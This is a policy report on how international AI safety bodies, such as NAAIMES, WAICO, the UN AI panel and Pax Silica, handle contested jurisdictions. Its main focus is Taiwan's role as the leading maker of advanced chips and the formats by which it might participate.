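# Membership tiers for international AI safety bodies and jurisdictions of contested status

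## Contested jurisdictions and why AI safety bodies need them

An AI safety body is an international network, organization or treaty arrangement that tests advanced AI, sets standards for it or oversees it. Governments set up these bodies and fill most of the seats, so membership tends to follow statehood. This works badly for some places that matter a good deal for AI. A contested jurisdiction is a territory with its own working government whose statehood a significant number of states deny. Examples include Palestine, Kosovo and Taiwan, which is the most consequential for AI because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Older organizations in trade, health, aviation, fisheries and nuclear energy faced the same problem long ago and responded with various participation formats, the legal or practical forms in which a jurisdiction takes part. Some also sorted their participants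 into membership tiers, classes that each have their own entry rule, rights and duties.

The difficulty is clearest for a body that wants to count, trace or inspect AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which a technical body would monitor AI chips through production, sale, transfer and installation, starting at fabrication, when circuits are built onto silicon wafers. Where tracking is not feasible, production would have to stop until the technical body declared the monitoring acceptable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) catalogues methods for checking compliance with such a treaty, including a documented chain of custody for chips and physical inspection of fabs (chip factories) with human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits.

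All of this depends on inspectors having access to the fab. If the fab is in a territory outside the agreement, nobody there has promised to admit them or halt production. A register could start with importers or data centers instead, but it would then count only chips that reached a declared buyer. It would lack the fab's own output figures, which inspectors would use to look for missing chips.

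### Taiwan's share of chips and servers

How much such a register would miss depends on what is counted. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI requires. Glaser's *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations* (2026) puts Taiwan's share at more than 90% for the most advanced chips and over 60% for all semiconductors. Figures for 2023 from the market research firm TrendForce, reported by the trade outlet Evertiq, are lower and measure capacity rather than output. Taiwan had 68% of the world's advanced capacity if "advanced" means the 16/14-nanometer generation and newer, and nearly 80% if it means 7-nanometer and newer. The often-quoted 69.9% is TSMC's share of worldwide contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, regardless of where its plants are, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides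 AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026).

Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity will probably fall. TSMC is investing US$265 billion in Arizona, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026), although in May 2026 the Stimson Center counted only one working fab there out of six planned. TrendForce projected that Taiwan would hold 60% of advanced capacity in 2027. Even at that share, a chip register without Taiwan would cover at most 40% of advanced capacity.

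Figures for servers, the finished machines that hold the chips, need more careful interpretation. Taiwan's economics ministry put Taiwan's share of global AI server shipments at over 90% (Chuang and Ke, *Taiwan delivers over 90% of global AI server shipments, says MOEA*, March 2024). But the ministry was counting shipments by Taiwanese manufacturers, which have sites in Taiwan, China, the United States, Southeast Asia and Mexico (Taipei Times, 2026). Focus Taiwan reported in September 2026 that the last stages, assembling servers and fitting them into racks, are more likely to take place overseas. Mexico alone exported $46.9 billion in enterprise servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026).

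Inspectors who want to see finished AI servers can often ask a recognized state for permission, but there are few places outside Taiwan where they can see leading-edge wafers. The case for including Taiwan rests mostly on its fabs and, for servers, on the records its companies keep at their head offices.

### What contested status is, and what it is not

Taiwan's elected leaders govern 23.3 million people, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims sovereignty over the island but has never controlled it. As of August 2025, 12 countries recognized the government in Taipei under its formal name, the Republic of China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025). Another 58 members of the United Nations hosted an unofficial Taiwanese office.

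The problem of contested status differs from China's absence from Western-led groups, which is a matter of trust or rivalry. Nobody doubts that China is a state, so the members could invite it tomorrow without negotiating what name it would use.

Hong Kong and Macau look closer to Taiwan, since each has its own customs regime and currency and takes part in some economic bodies under its own name. But they do so with the permission of Beijing, whose sovereignty over them is recognized. The Chinese government claims the same authority over Taiwan's participation in international bodies, which Taipei denies. In May 2026 China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced a decision "not to approve the Taiwan region's participation" in that year's World Health Assembly, as Focus Taiwan's *U.S., EU support Taiwan after no WHA invite for 10th straight year* reported.

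Contested jurisdictions are especially hard for an inspecting body to handle. On Beijing's view, a Chinese signature on an AI treaty would cover the fabs in Hsinchu and Tainan, but inspectors would still need Taipei's permission to enter them.

### Resolution 2758 and its rival readings

Most arguments about Taiwan's place in international organizations come back to UN General Assembly Resolution 2758. After losing the civil war on the mainland in 1949, the government of the Republic of China moved to Taiwan but kept China's UN seat until 1971. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 25 October that year by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (Thant, 1971) contains the full wording. The resolution, which does not contain the word "Taiwan", restored "all its rights" to the People's Republic of China (PRC) and recognized its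 representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations. It also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then president in Taipei, from the UN and "all the organizations related to it".

Beijing holds that Resolution 2758 settled the representation of the whole of China, including Taiwan. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that the PRC replaced the Republic of China in 1949 as the government of the same country, whose territory did not change. It adds that the United Nations accepts representatives only from sovereign states, and that Taiwan, as part of China, is not one. According to the ministry, the drafters had good reason to leave out the name "Republic of China", since the government using it no longer had authority to act for any state.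 The ministry also points to a rival American-backed draft that would have seated both governments. The Assembly never voted on that draft once Resolution 2758 had passed, and Beijing treats this as a rejection of "two Chinas".

Taipei's foreign ministry bases its argument on the fact that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan. *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國* (張, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, covers the ministry's statement for the resolution's 55th year. The ministry said that the resolution neither makes Taiwan part of China nor authorizes the PRC to represent it, and that only Taiwan's elected government can speak for its people in the UN system. Washington's reading overlaps with this. Congress found, in a provision of the U.S. Code, that the resolution "does not address the issue of representation of Taiwan and its people", and a State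 Department spokesperson said in March 2025 that it does not preclude Taiwan's "meaningful participation" in the UN system. The Congressional Research Service lists six national parliaments and the European Parliament that have passed motions against Beijing's interpretation since 2024.

On the wording alone, Taipei and Washington have the stronger argument. The resolution settles who holds China's seat, but it contains nothing about Taiwan or the extent of China's territory. Beijing's reading applies to Taiwan only if Taiwan is part of China, which the position paper assumes. But the stronger textual argument helps Taipei little, because the resolution does not admit Taiwan to the UN either, and a new member needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where China has a veto.

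UN agencies also do not rely on the wording of the 1971 resolution alone. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs has issued opinions, quoted in Beijing's paper, that treat Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status". In 2007 the Secretary-General rejected Taiwan's membership application because of such an opinion, without passing the application to the member states. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative American think tank, objects that the opinion went well beyond the resolution, which seems right as a reading of the text. The UN has nevertheless continued the practice. *Taiwan and the Myth of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* (Wu and Lin, 2024) recounts that when a journalist asked about Taiwan in May 2024, a UN spokesperson answered that the organization follows the resolution and mentioned Taiwan "as a province of China".

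Agencies have made exceptions, however. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, and the civil aviation assembly as a guest in 2013. Beijing assented in those years, while the resolution stayed the same throughout. UN agencies appear to let Taiwan attend if China does not object, and to use the resolution as the legal ground for excluding it if China does.

Bodies outside the UN system are under no such rule, but Beijing's reading of the resolution has influenced some of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the PRC has persuaded governments to cite the resolution when expelling Taiwan from organizations unrelated to the United Nations.

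### The American distinction between kinds of organization

Since 1994 the United States has supported Taiwan's full membership in international organizations that do not require their members to be states, and encouraged its "meaningful participation" short of membership in those that do. Congress wrote a version of this policy into law in the TAIPEI Act of 2019, which it amended in 2022. The act makes it American policy to advocate Taiwan's membership in organizations that do not require statehood and in which the United States participates, and observer status for Taiwan in "other appropriate international organizations".

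The distinction was still policy in late 2026, though somewhat weakened. The State Department restated its support for Taiwan's participation in international organizations in May. In August it backed Taiwan's continued place in the Pacific Islands Forum, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. backs Taiwan's continued participation in Pacific Islands Forum* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that "our policy on Taiwan is not changing", and that the American ambassador in Beijing repeated the point in September after President Trump met Xi Jinping. In November the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Trump as telling Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). That old formula has no direct bearing on which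 organizations Taiwan may join.

Elsewhere, US support for Taiwan's participation in international organizations has weakened. Glaser notes that the State Department took down its public fact sheet on Taiwan in 2025 and had not restored it by March 2026. The United States has also been leaving organizations, including the World Health Organization. Because the statutory promise on membership applies only to bodies in which the United States takes part, it covers fewer bodies with each departure. Congress, however, has moved in the other direction. A recent law directs the American governor of the International Monetary Fund to support Taiwan's admission, although the Fund admits only "countries" and the State Department does not recognize Taiwan as a sovereign state. The line between the two kinds of organization is evidently less fixed than the 1994 formula suggests.

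### The formats, in rough order of rights

- Guest: the host or chair invites the jurisdiction to one meeting, and it has no status afterwards.
- Observer: it may attend and usually speak but not vote, under standing status or by repeated invitation.
- Non-signatory participant: it attends and cooperates with an arrangement without signing the founding text.
- Regulator: an agency, or sometimes a company, joins technical work in its own name, and the territory's status need not come up.
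- Fishing entity: fisheries law binds the fleet's home government without calling it a state, with a say in decisions that varies by commission.
- Member economy: it is a full member of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, which avoids calling its members states.
- Separate customs territory: it is a full member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) because it runs its own external trade policy, whether or not it is a state.
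- Full member without a special category: it votes, may hold office and carries every duty, if need be under a negotiated name, as Taiwan does in the Asian Development Bank as "Taipei, China".

The order is approximate, and the last three entries make concessions in wording more than in rights. An inspected non-member does not fit on the scale, because it accepts accounting rules and visits from inspectors but has no seat, leaving it with heavy duties and fewer rights than a guest. Many of these arrangements also rely on a without-prejudice clause, which says that taking part changes nobody's legal position on status.

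### Three yardsticks, and a problem of cause and effect

Formal rights are a poor guide to what a participation format achieves. A jurisdiction can be an observer for years and learn nothing it could not have read in the press. We can compare the formats on three criteria, provided we are strict about the evidence.

The evidence of participation in information sharing is the documents and alerts that the jurisdiction received, how promptly they came, and what it sent in return. An invitation is weak evidence. Participation in technical standards means helping to write them, for example by having a place in the drafting group or making a proposal that was included in the text. Adoption alone is not evidence of participation, because many jurisdictions adopt standards that others wrote. Compliance means conformity measured by an inspection, an audit or a grade from outside reviewers, so a government's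 pledge to follow the rules does not qualify.

Even good evidence of this sort is hard to interpret, because invitations to Taiwan have risen and fallen with relations across the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan's years as a health observer coincided with a thaw. They ended after Tsai Ing-wen, whose party rejects Beijing's terms for dialogue, became president in 2016, and Glaser records no official dialogue between the two governments since. Suppose that Taiwan received more health alerts in 2012 than in 2018. A before-and-after comparison could not show whether this was due to the observer seat or to the warmer relations that produced it, which would also have made officials in Beijing and Geneva more willing to pass on information by any route.

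Full membership probably reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Next-Generation Perspectives on Taiwan* (Feinberg, Ferren and colleagues, 2026), a German Marshall Fund collection, describes how Taiwan, a full member of the WTO, withdrew from the organization's ministerial conference in March 2026 after the host, Cameroon, issued travel documents calling it "Taiwan, Province of China". Comparisons between formats that operated in the same years and under the same political conditions are more informative, as are records that show which channel a particular document or inspection result went through.

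## Who may join the AI bodies that exist now

Most AI safety bodies are too young for us to compare years when Taiwan took part with years when it didn't. The main network of government testing institutes dates from November 2024, and China's new AI organization from July 2026. But their lists of participants, and what we know of their entry rules, give some idea of whether a contested jurisdiction could join.

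### A network of institutes with no published entry rule

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) works on methods for testing advanced AI models. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members were the same when the network met in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

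The network's announcements contain no procedure for admitting an eleventh member, and searches have so far found none elsewhere. Two details are mildly encouraging for Taiwan. The European Union is a member, so the network cannot require every member to be a state. UK AISI also describes the network as one of "Institutes", which suggests that a testing agency could join in its own name without settling the status of its territory. But Britain's AI minister praised the network for "bringing nations together", and no government objects to the EU's presence in international bodies the way Beijing objects to Taiwan's. Without a written rule, admission probably depends on the ten members agreeing, and any of them might prefer to avoid a quarrel with China.

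Staying outside the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is less of a disadvantage than it may seem, because the network publishes its main product. Its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. It explains how to choose a benchmark, get the model to perform at its best, and log and debug the run. It is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models that others have built, and those in Taiwan could already follow all of it.

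But only members write the guidance. Singapore's institute wrote a companion piece on how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's wrote one on what evaluators should disclose, and France's wrote one on what to test first when money and time are short. The members will next agree on practices for testing AI agents. This guidance lacks the force of the formal standards that ISO's AI committee writes, but evaluators may well treat it as the default.

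Outsiders have some influence on the agenda. Researchers and companies joined the members for discussions in San Diego, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five questions that members' talks with industry left open. The Singaporean, Canadian and French pieces each answer one. A Taiwanese chip company or university could presumably take part in such discussions without anyone having to decide Taiwan's status.

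A seat would probably matter more for information sharing. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but wants evaluators to withhold dangerous details, such as test data on chemical and biological weapons or successful ways to bypass a model's safeguards. If members exchange that material privately, non-members do not see it. Members and non-members cannot be compared on compliance, because the network advises evaluators and does not carry out inspections. Researchers have proposed membership tiers for the network, but its own publications mention no status other than member.

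### Bodies open to every state

The United Nations has two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set the terms of reference for both on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325 (cited here in its Russian text, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*).

The panel's members serve as individual experts, so a scientist from Taiwan could in principle join without the UN recognizing Taiwan as a state. Taiwan's government would gain little from this, since it would have no seat and no right to the panel's papers. The dialogue is a meeting of governments, so Taiwan's government could probably attend only when Beijing does not object, as with international health and aviation bodies.

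Premier Li Qiang announced China's own initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, 曹 and 孙 reported for the state news agency Xinhua (*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

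WAICO could matter for technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source software, and it does not list inspection. RCC is a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founding members belong.

Limited searches in English, Chinese and Russian did not find the text of the agreement, so its terms for members, and whether it has any for observers, could not be checked. The Chinese legislature's decision to ratify it, which appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence without the agreement attached. The foreign ministry's summary calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but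 does not explain how to join.

Chinese officials have varied the wording of their invitations to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. At the proposal stage, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu described membership as open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In June 2026 China welcomed "all parties" (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)). In November the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, welcomed more "countries". Given Beijing's position on Taiwan's status, the earlier phrases are little evidence that Taiwan could join, even though it has a willing government in the ordinary sense.

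The phrase "open to all countries" is ambiguous for other places besides Taiwan. Serbia, a founding member, claims Kosovo as its territory. Russia and Georgia have both signed, but Russia recognizes Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states, while Georgia considers them occupied Georgian territory. Someone will have to decide which of these places count as countries, but it is not known who will decide or what majority they will need.

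### Fifteen AI instruments, coded by entry rule

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of entry rules in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft from June 2026, a month before the signing. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team chose fifteen prominent international AI instruments and institutions to cover four blocs: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies of the Global South, and Chinese-led initiatives. They scored each one from its public documents.

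The paper's method has four entry categories. A values-gated body admits those who share certain political commitments, a regional body admits those in a given part of the world, and a universal-open body admits any state. The paper does not define the fourth category, capability-gated, though the name suggests a test of what a candidate can do. The published scores also use a fifth label, "club", for three cases. Each case also has two scores. The first measures breadth of membership, from 0 for a club to 1 for universal. The second measures institutional structure, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

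A further number, called orientation, describes what the instrument is for. The coders gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles and combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that rights and safety dominate, and a positive score means that sovereignty, development and openness dominate. The scores below are grouped by entry label.

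| Entry label | Instruments | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-open | WAICO; China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative; UNESCO's ethics recommendation; the UN panel and dialogue | 1.00 | 0.0 to +2.0 |
| Regional | African Union strategy; ASEAN guide; EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 to +1.5 |
| Club | BRICS statement; Bletchley summit; Seoul summit | 0.40 to 0.60 | −1.0 to +2.0 |
| Values-gated | Global Partnership on AI; NAAIMES, under its old name; G7 Hiroshima Process; Council of Europe convention | 0.25 to 0.50 | −1.5 to −1.0 |
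| Capability-gated | OECD AI Principles | 0.50 | −1.0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that bodies that screen members by shared values also tend to concentrate on rights and safety. They also conclude that WAICO, at +2.0 with full breadth, is designed to fill a position that no existing organization holds, as a body open to every state, with no test of values and a main focus on development. Only China's own 2023 initiative, which is a declaration rather than an organization, is close to that position. WAICO tied for the lowest score on machinery, at 1 out of 5, but it would probably score higher now that it has a founding agreement and 38 founding members.

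The link between values tests and a focus on safety looks solid for the cases chosen, since every values-gated body has a negative score and no universal one does. The claim that WAICO's position is otherwise empty is weaker. The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO's recommendation. UNESCO also has full breadth, and its score is only half a point, the smallest step on the scale, from that of the 2023 initiative. A second coder who read one principle differently could move UNESCO into the supposedly empty corner. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether different coders would agree, that it scored WAICO on stated intentions, and that its fifteen cases are a small part of a field of more than a hundred bodies.

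The paper makes predictions that others can use to test its reading. It expects WAICO's membership to lean toward developing countries that are largely missing from the Western-led bodies, and the signatures so far fit this reasonably well. It also expects the founding arrangements to set no political condition on membership, but nobody can check this without their text.

The paper describes WAICO as "an organization that asks only that they be sovereign" and gives it the highest possible score for breadth, but does not discuss the sovereignty condition that remains without a values test. Most governments meet that condition easily, but it is the only obstacle for a contested jurisdiction. No change of policy in Taipei or Pristina could remove it, because sovereignty here depends on recognition by other governments, whereas a values test at least concerns something the candidate can control.

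Ranking the bodies by how likely they are to admit Taiwan would therefore give a different order. WAICO and the UN dialogue, with breadth scores of 1.00, would be near the bottom. NAAIMES has the lowest breadth score of the fifteen, 0.25, but it might be the easiest to enter because ten like-minded members could simply agree to admit Taiwan. It would be better to score whether a body requires statehood separately from what else it requires.

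The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, and its Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) fall somewhere in between. GPAI's founders tied it to human rights and shared democratic values, and Taiwan, which elects its government, would have little trouble meeting that standard. The OECD's "capability-gated" label applies to its AI Principles, which are a recommendation to governments, rather than to membership of the organization. Taiwan would pass most tests of capability. But both labels describe only a condition, and do not settle who votes on a candidate or whether one worried member can block it. Getting through that procedure is likely to be harder for Taiwan than meeting the conditions.

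### A proposed new body, and a declaration that companies signed

None of the organizations so far has the power to check whether anyone follows its rules. The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026, proposes an organization that might have that power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders and ministers of 21 countries signed the call together with the European Commission. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Norway, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

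The statement calls for mandatory testing of AI models before release by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It calls on UN member states to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

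Taiwan's absence would be most awkward in this kind of body, at least if verification came to include chips, as it would under the draft treaty in the previous section. Yet the request goes to UN members, and Taiwan is not one. Whether Taiwan could join would depend largely on whether those members put the new body inside the UN system. There it would inherit the practice built on Resolution 2758, but if members founded it by a separate treaty, they could write their own entry rule, perhaps one for jurisdictions rather than states. This choice is still open, because members have been asked only to consider the idea.

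Governments are under some pressure to decide soon. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to agree within a year on a "globally inclusive" approach to the dangers of AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The UN usually takes that phrase to mean including every member state, so a framework could meet that description and still leave out Taiwan, which is not a member state but makes most of the advanced chips.

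Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and the signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. France, Japan and the UK had not joined the September call.

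The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they recognized a role for NAAIMES in making methods and results comparable and accessible across regions. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Taiwan could read both. The signatories also committed to sharing information and to early warning systems for serious incidents. Being included would matter more to Taiwan here, but so far the signatories have agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for this would help.

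The declaration's company signatories are relevant to contested jurisdictions because a company can sign beside a head of government without anyone asking whether its home territory is a state. TSMC, which controls the fabs that a chip register would need to cover, could in principle do the same. However, no company that signed in Paris runs a chip factory, and the developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation, and build in ways to shut the models down. A chipmaker would need to make different promises, about output records and access for inspectors. A company also cannot bind its government, which could change the law or refuse visas to the inspectors.

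The declaration contains no clause on how others may sign later. It lists its public signatories under the heading "Heads of States and Governments", and a president of Taiwan would have trouble signing there without provoking the argument over Taiwan's status that the companies avoid.

### What Taiwan has so far

Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center would be an obvious candidate if an AI safety body wanted a Taiwanese agency to participate. The digital affairs minister, Lin Yi-ching, said in a speech reported by Taiwan News that the center had assessed 163 large language models. It judged them on their understanding of traditional Chinese and of Taiwanese society, and on whether they fit Taiwan's values. The center will also evaluate specialized models to meet industry's needs.

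This testing is substantial, but it overlaps only partly with what NAAIMES does. The network's members agree that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, since a model's safeguards may work differently across them. The center could contribute there, because none of the ten members uses traditional Chinese as its main written language. But none of the three criteria measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade human control. Lin said that the evaluations help users understand the risks of different models, but the center seems to have concentrated mostly on the risk that a model will misunderstand or misrepresent Taiwan, and a network of safety evaluators would probably want to see other risks tested too.

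Taiwan does have a formal place in one intergovernmental group that deals with AI as a side matter. Since 2023 it has been an observer in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Taiwan co-signed three of the coalition's joint statements in 2025, according to *International AI Initiatives*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. One called for AI governance centered on human rights, another dealt with internet shutdowns in armed conflict, and the third dealt with public digital infrastructure.

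Co-signing is slightly more than observers can normally do, but it is still weak evidence by our yardsticks. It does not show that Taiwan helped write the statements, which set political principles rather than technical standards. The statements may be most useful to Taipei as a record of the kind of commitments looked for by bodies that admit members based on their values, such as GPAI.

Otherwise, Taiwan conducts its AI diplomacy mostly through Washington. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026) reported in September that Lin met American officials, think tanks and technology companies in Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity. Taiwan also takes part as a non-signatory in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. A brief news search found no public bid by Taipei for a place in NAAIMES or at the AI summits. Taipei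 may have asked privately, or it may have judged that a public refusal would be worse than no answer.

Taipei has recently tried another approach, founding an organization itself. *A table, not a seat* (Huljak, 2026) reports that on 19 September 2026 Taiwan launched the World Alliance for Disaster Management, which President Lai Ching-te called "the first intergovernmental organization spearheaded and established by Taiwan in 55 years". A Taiwanese-led AI body would face no dispute over whether Taiwan could join. But it would need the governments that host the leading AI developers, above all the United States and China, and Beijing seems very unlikely to accept an invitation from Taipei.

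## Pax Silica: taking part without signing

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The US State Department launched it in December 2025, and Taiwan has taken part from the start without signing the founding declaration. The other participants want Taiwan there because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, which is also why an AI safety body would want it. But Pax Silica deals with supply and economic security rather than AI safety, it has no inspectors, and China is not a participant. It therefore shows how governments can include a contested jurisdiction in their meetings, but not whether the arrangement would survive if factories had to admit inspectors or if Beijing had a say.

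### What signatories commit to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025) is a short list of shared beliefs and intentions. Signatories intend to cooperate on investment security and infrastructure, reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and build trusted networks and data centers. They will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. One clause comes close to the work of an AI safety body, since it recognizes the importance of cooperating to enforce each signatory's own rules on sensitive technologies. The declaration does not mention testing models, reporting accidents or limiting what anyone builds.

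The declaration is also non-binding, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information in *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). It has no entry rule, voting procedure or secretariat, so a signature brings no stated rights. Its wording does not exclude Taiwan. It refers to both "our nations" and "our respective economies", and it does not limit signature to states.

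In June 2026 participants signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which favors an approach to AI that promotes "entrepreneurship and innovation". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government could sign both texts without promising anything about safety. Nearly three dozen economies signed the joint statement when the declaration had only 24 signatories, so an economy evidently did not have to sign the declaration to sign related documents.

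### Taiwan's status from December 2025 to December 2026

The first summit took place in Washington on 12 December 2025. Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed the declaration there, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The State Department's advance list of participants and guest contributors did not include Taiwan. But the Taipei Times reported that a fact sheet on the initiative's website credited Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD with "guest contributions". A few days later, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who runs the initiative, confirmed that Taiwan had accepted an invitation and attended.

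Taiwan's position became more formal on 27 January 2026, when it and the United States issued a joint statement on Pax Silica and economic security. The American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, which serve as unofficial embassies, signed the statement. Helberg and Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, only witnessed the signing, according to BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*. Both sides agreed to "endorse the principles" of the declaration and to work "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". Focus Taiwan noted that the statement did not address whether Taiwan would become a signatory.

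Taiwan had earlier supported an international text without signing it. In 2016, the United States and other governments issued a joint declaration on exports of armed drones, and Taiwan issued its own statement of support. In *AIT Welcomes Taiwan’s Statement of Support for Joint Declaration*, the American Institute in Taiwan praised this as the conduct of a responsible actor on export control.

Taiwan was a "non-signatory participant" at the second summit, on 25 June 2026, represented by its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The EU, Germany and the Netherlands were among those that signed the declaration that week. Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026) lists all 24 signatories and mentions Taiwan separately, as having endorsed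 the principles through the joint statement.

The EU had thus gone from guest to signatory in a little over six months, while Taiwan had not. Taiwan's contested status may not be the whole explanation, because the other two guests from December, Canada and the OECD, are not on the June list either. Canada is an undisputed state and a close partner of most of the signatories, so some guests evidently remain non-signatories for other reasons.

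The initiative continued to grow after the summit. Italy was due to sign a related cooperation agreement with the United States on 31 July, according to *Italy, US to sign Pax Silica pact on AI, chip supply chains* (Wang, 2026). Searches up to early December 2026 found no report that Taiwan had signed the declaration or that Washington had publicly invited it to.

### Why Taiwan has not signed

Chen, Wu and Gorin report in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* that their channel, TaiwanPlus, asked Helberg after the first summit why Taiwan, the leading supplier of AI chips, was not a full member. According to the Taipei Times, Helberg said Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei under the US-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue. Asked whether Taiwan had a path to full participation, he requested "a little bit of room" for sensitive bilateral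 conversations.

The explanation is probably true, since the January statement did come out of that dialogue, but it does not explain why Taiwan could not also sign the declaration. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that Japan signed a joint statement with the United States just before the first summit. Japan then signed the declaration too, apparently without anyone worrying about duplication.

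Diplomatic caution seems a better explanation, although Helberg did not offer it. If Taiwan signed the declaration, Germany, India and the other signatories would share a document with a government they do not recognize, and each could expect a protest from Beijing. A statement between two unofficial offices limits the problem to the United States, which has handled its relations with Taiwan this way for decades. This would also explain why Washington welcomed Taiwanese officials at the meeting but did not list Taiwan as a signatory. It remains an inference, and Canada's absence from the list shows that contested status is not the only reason a government might be missing.

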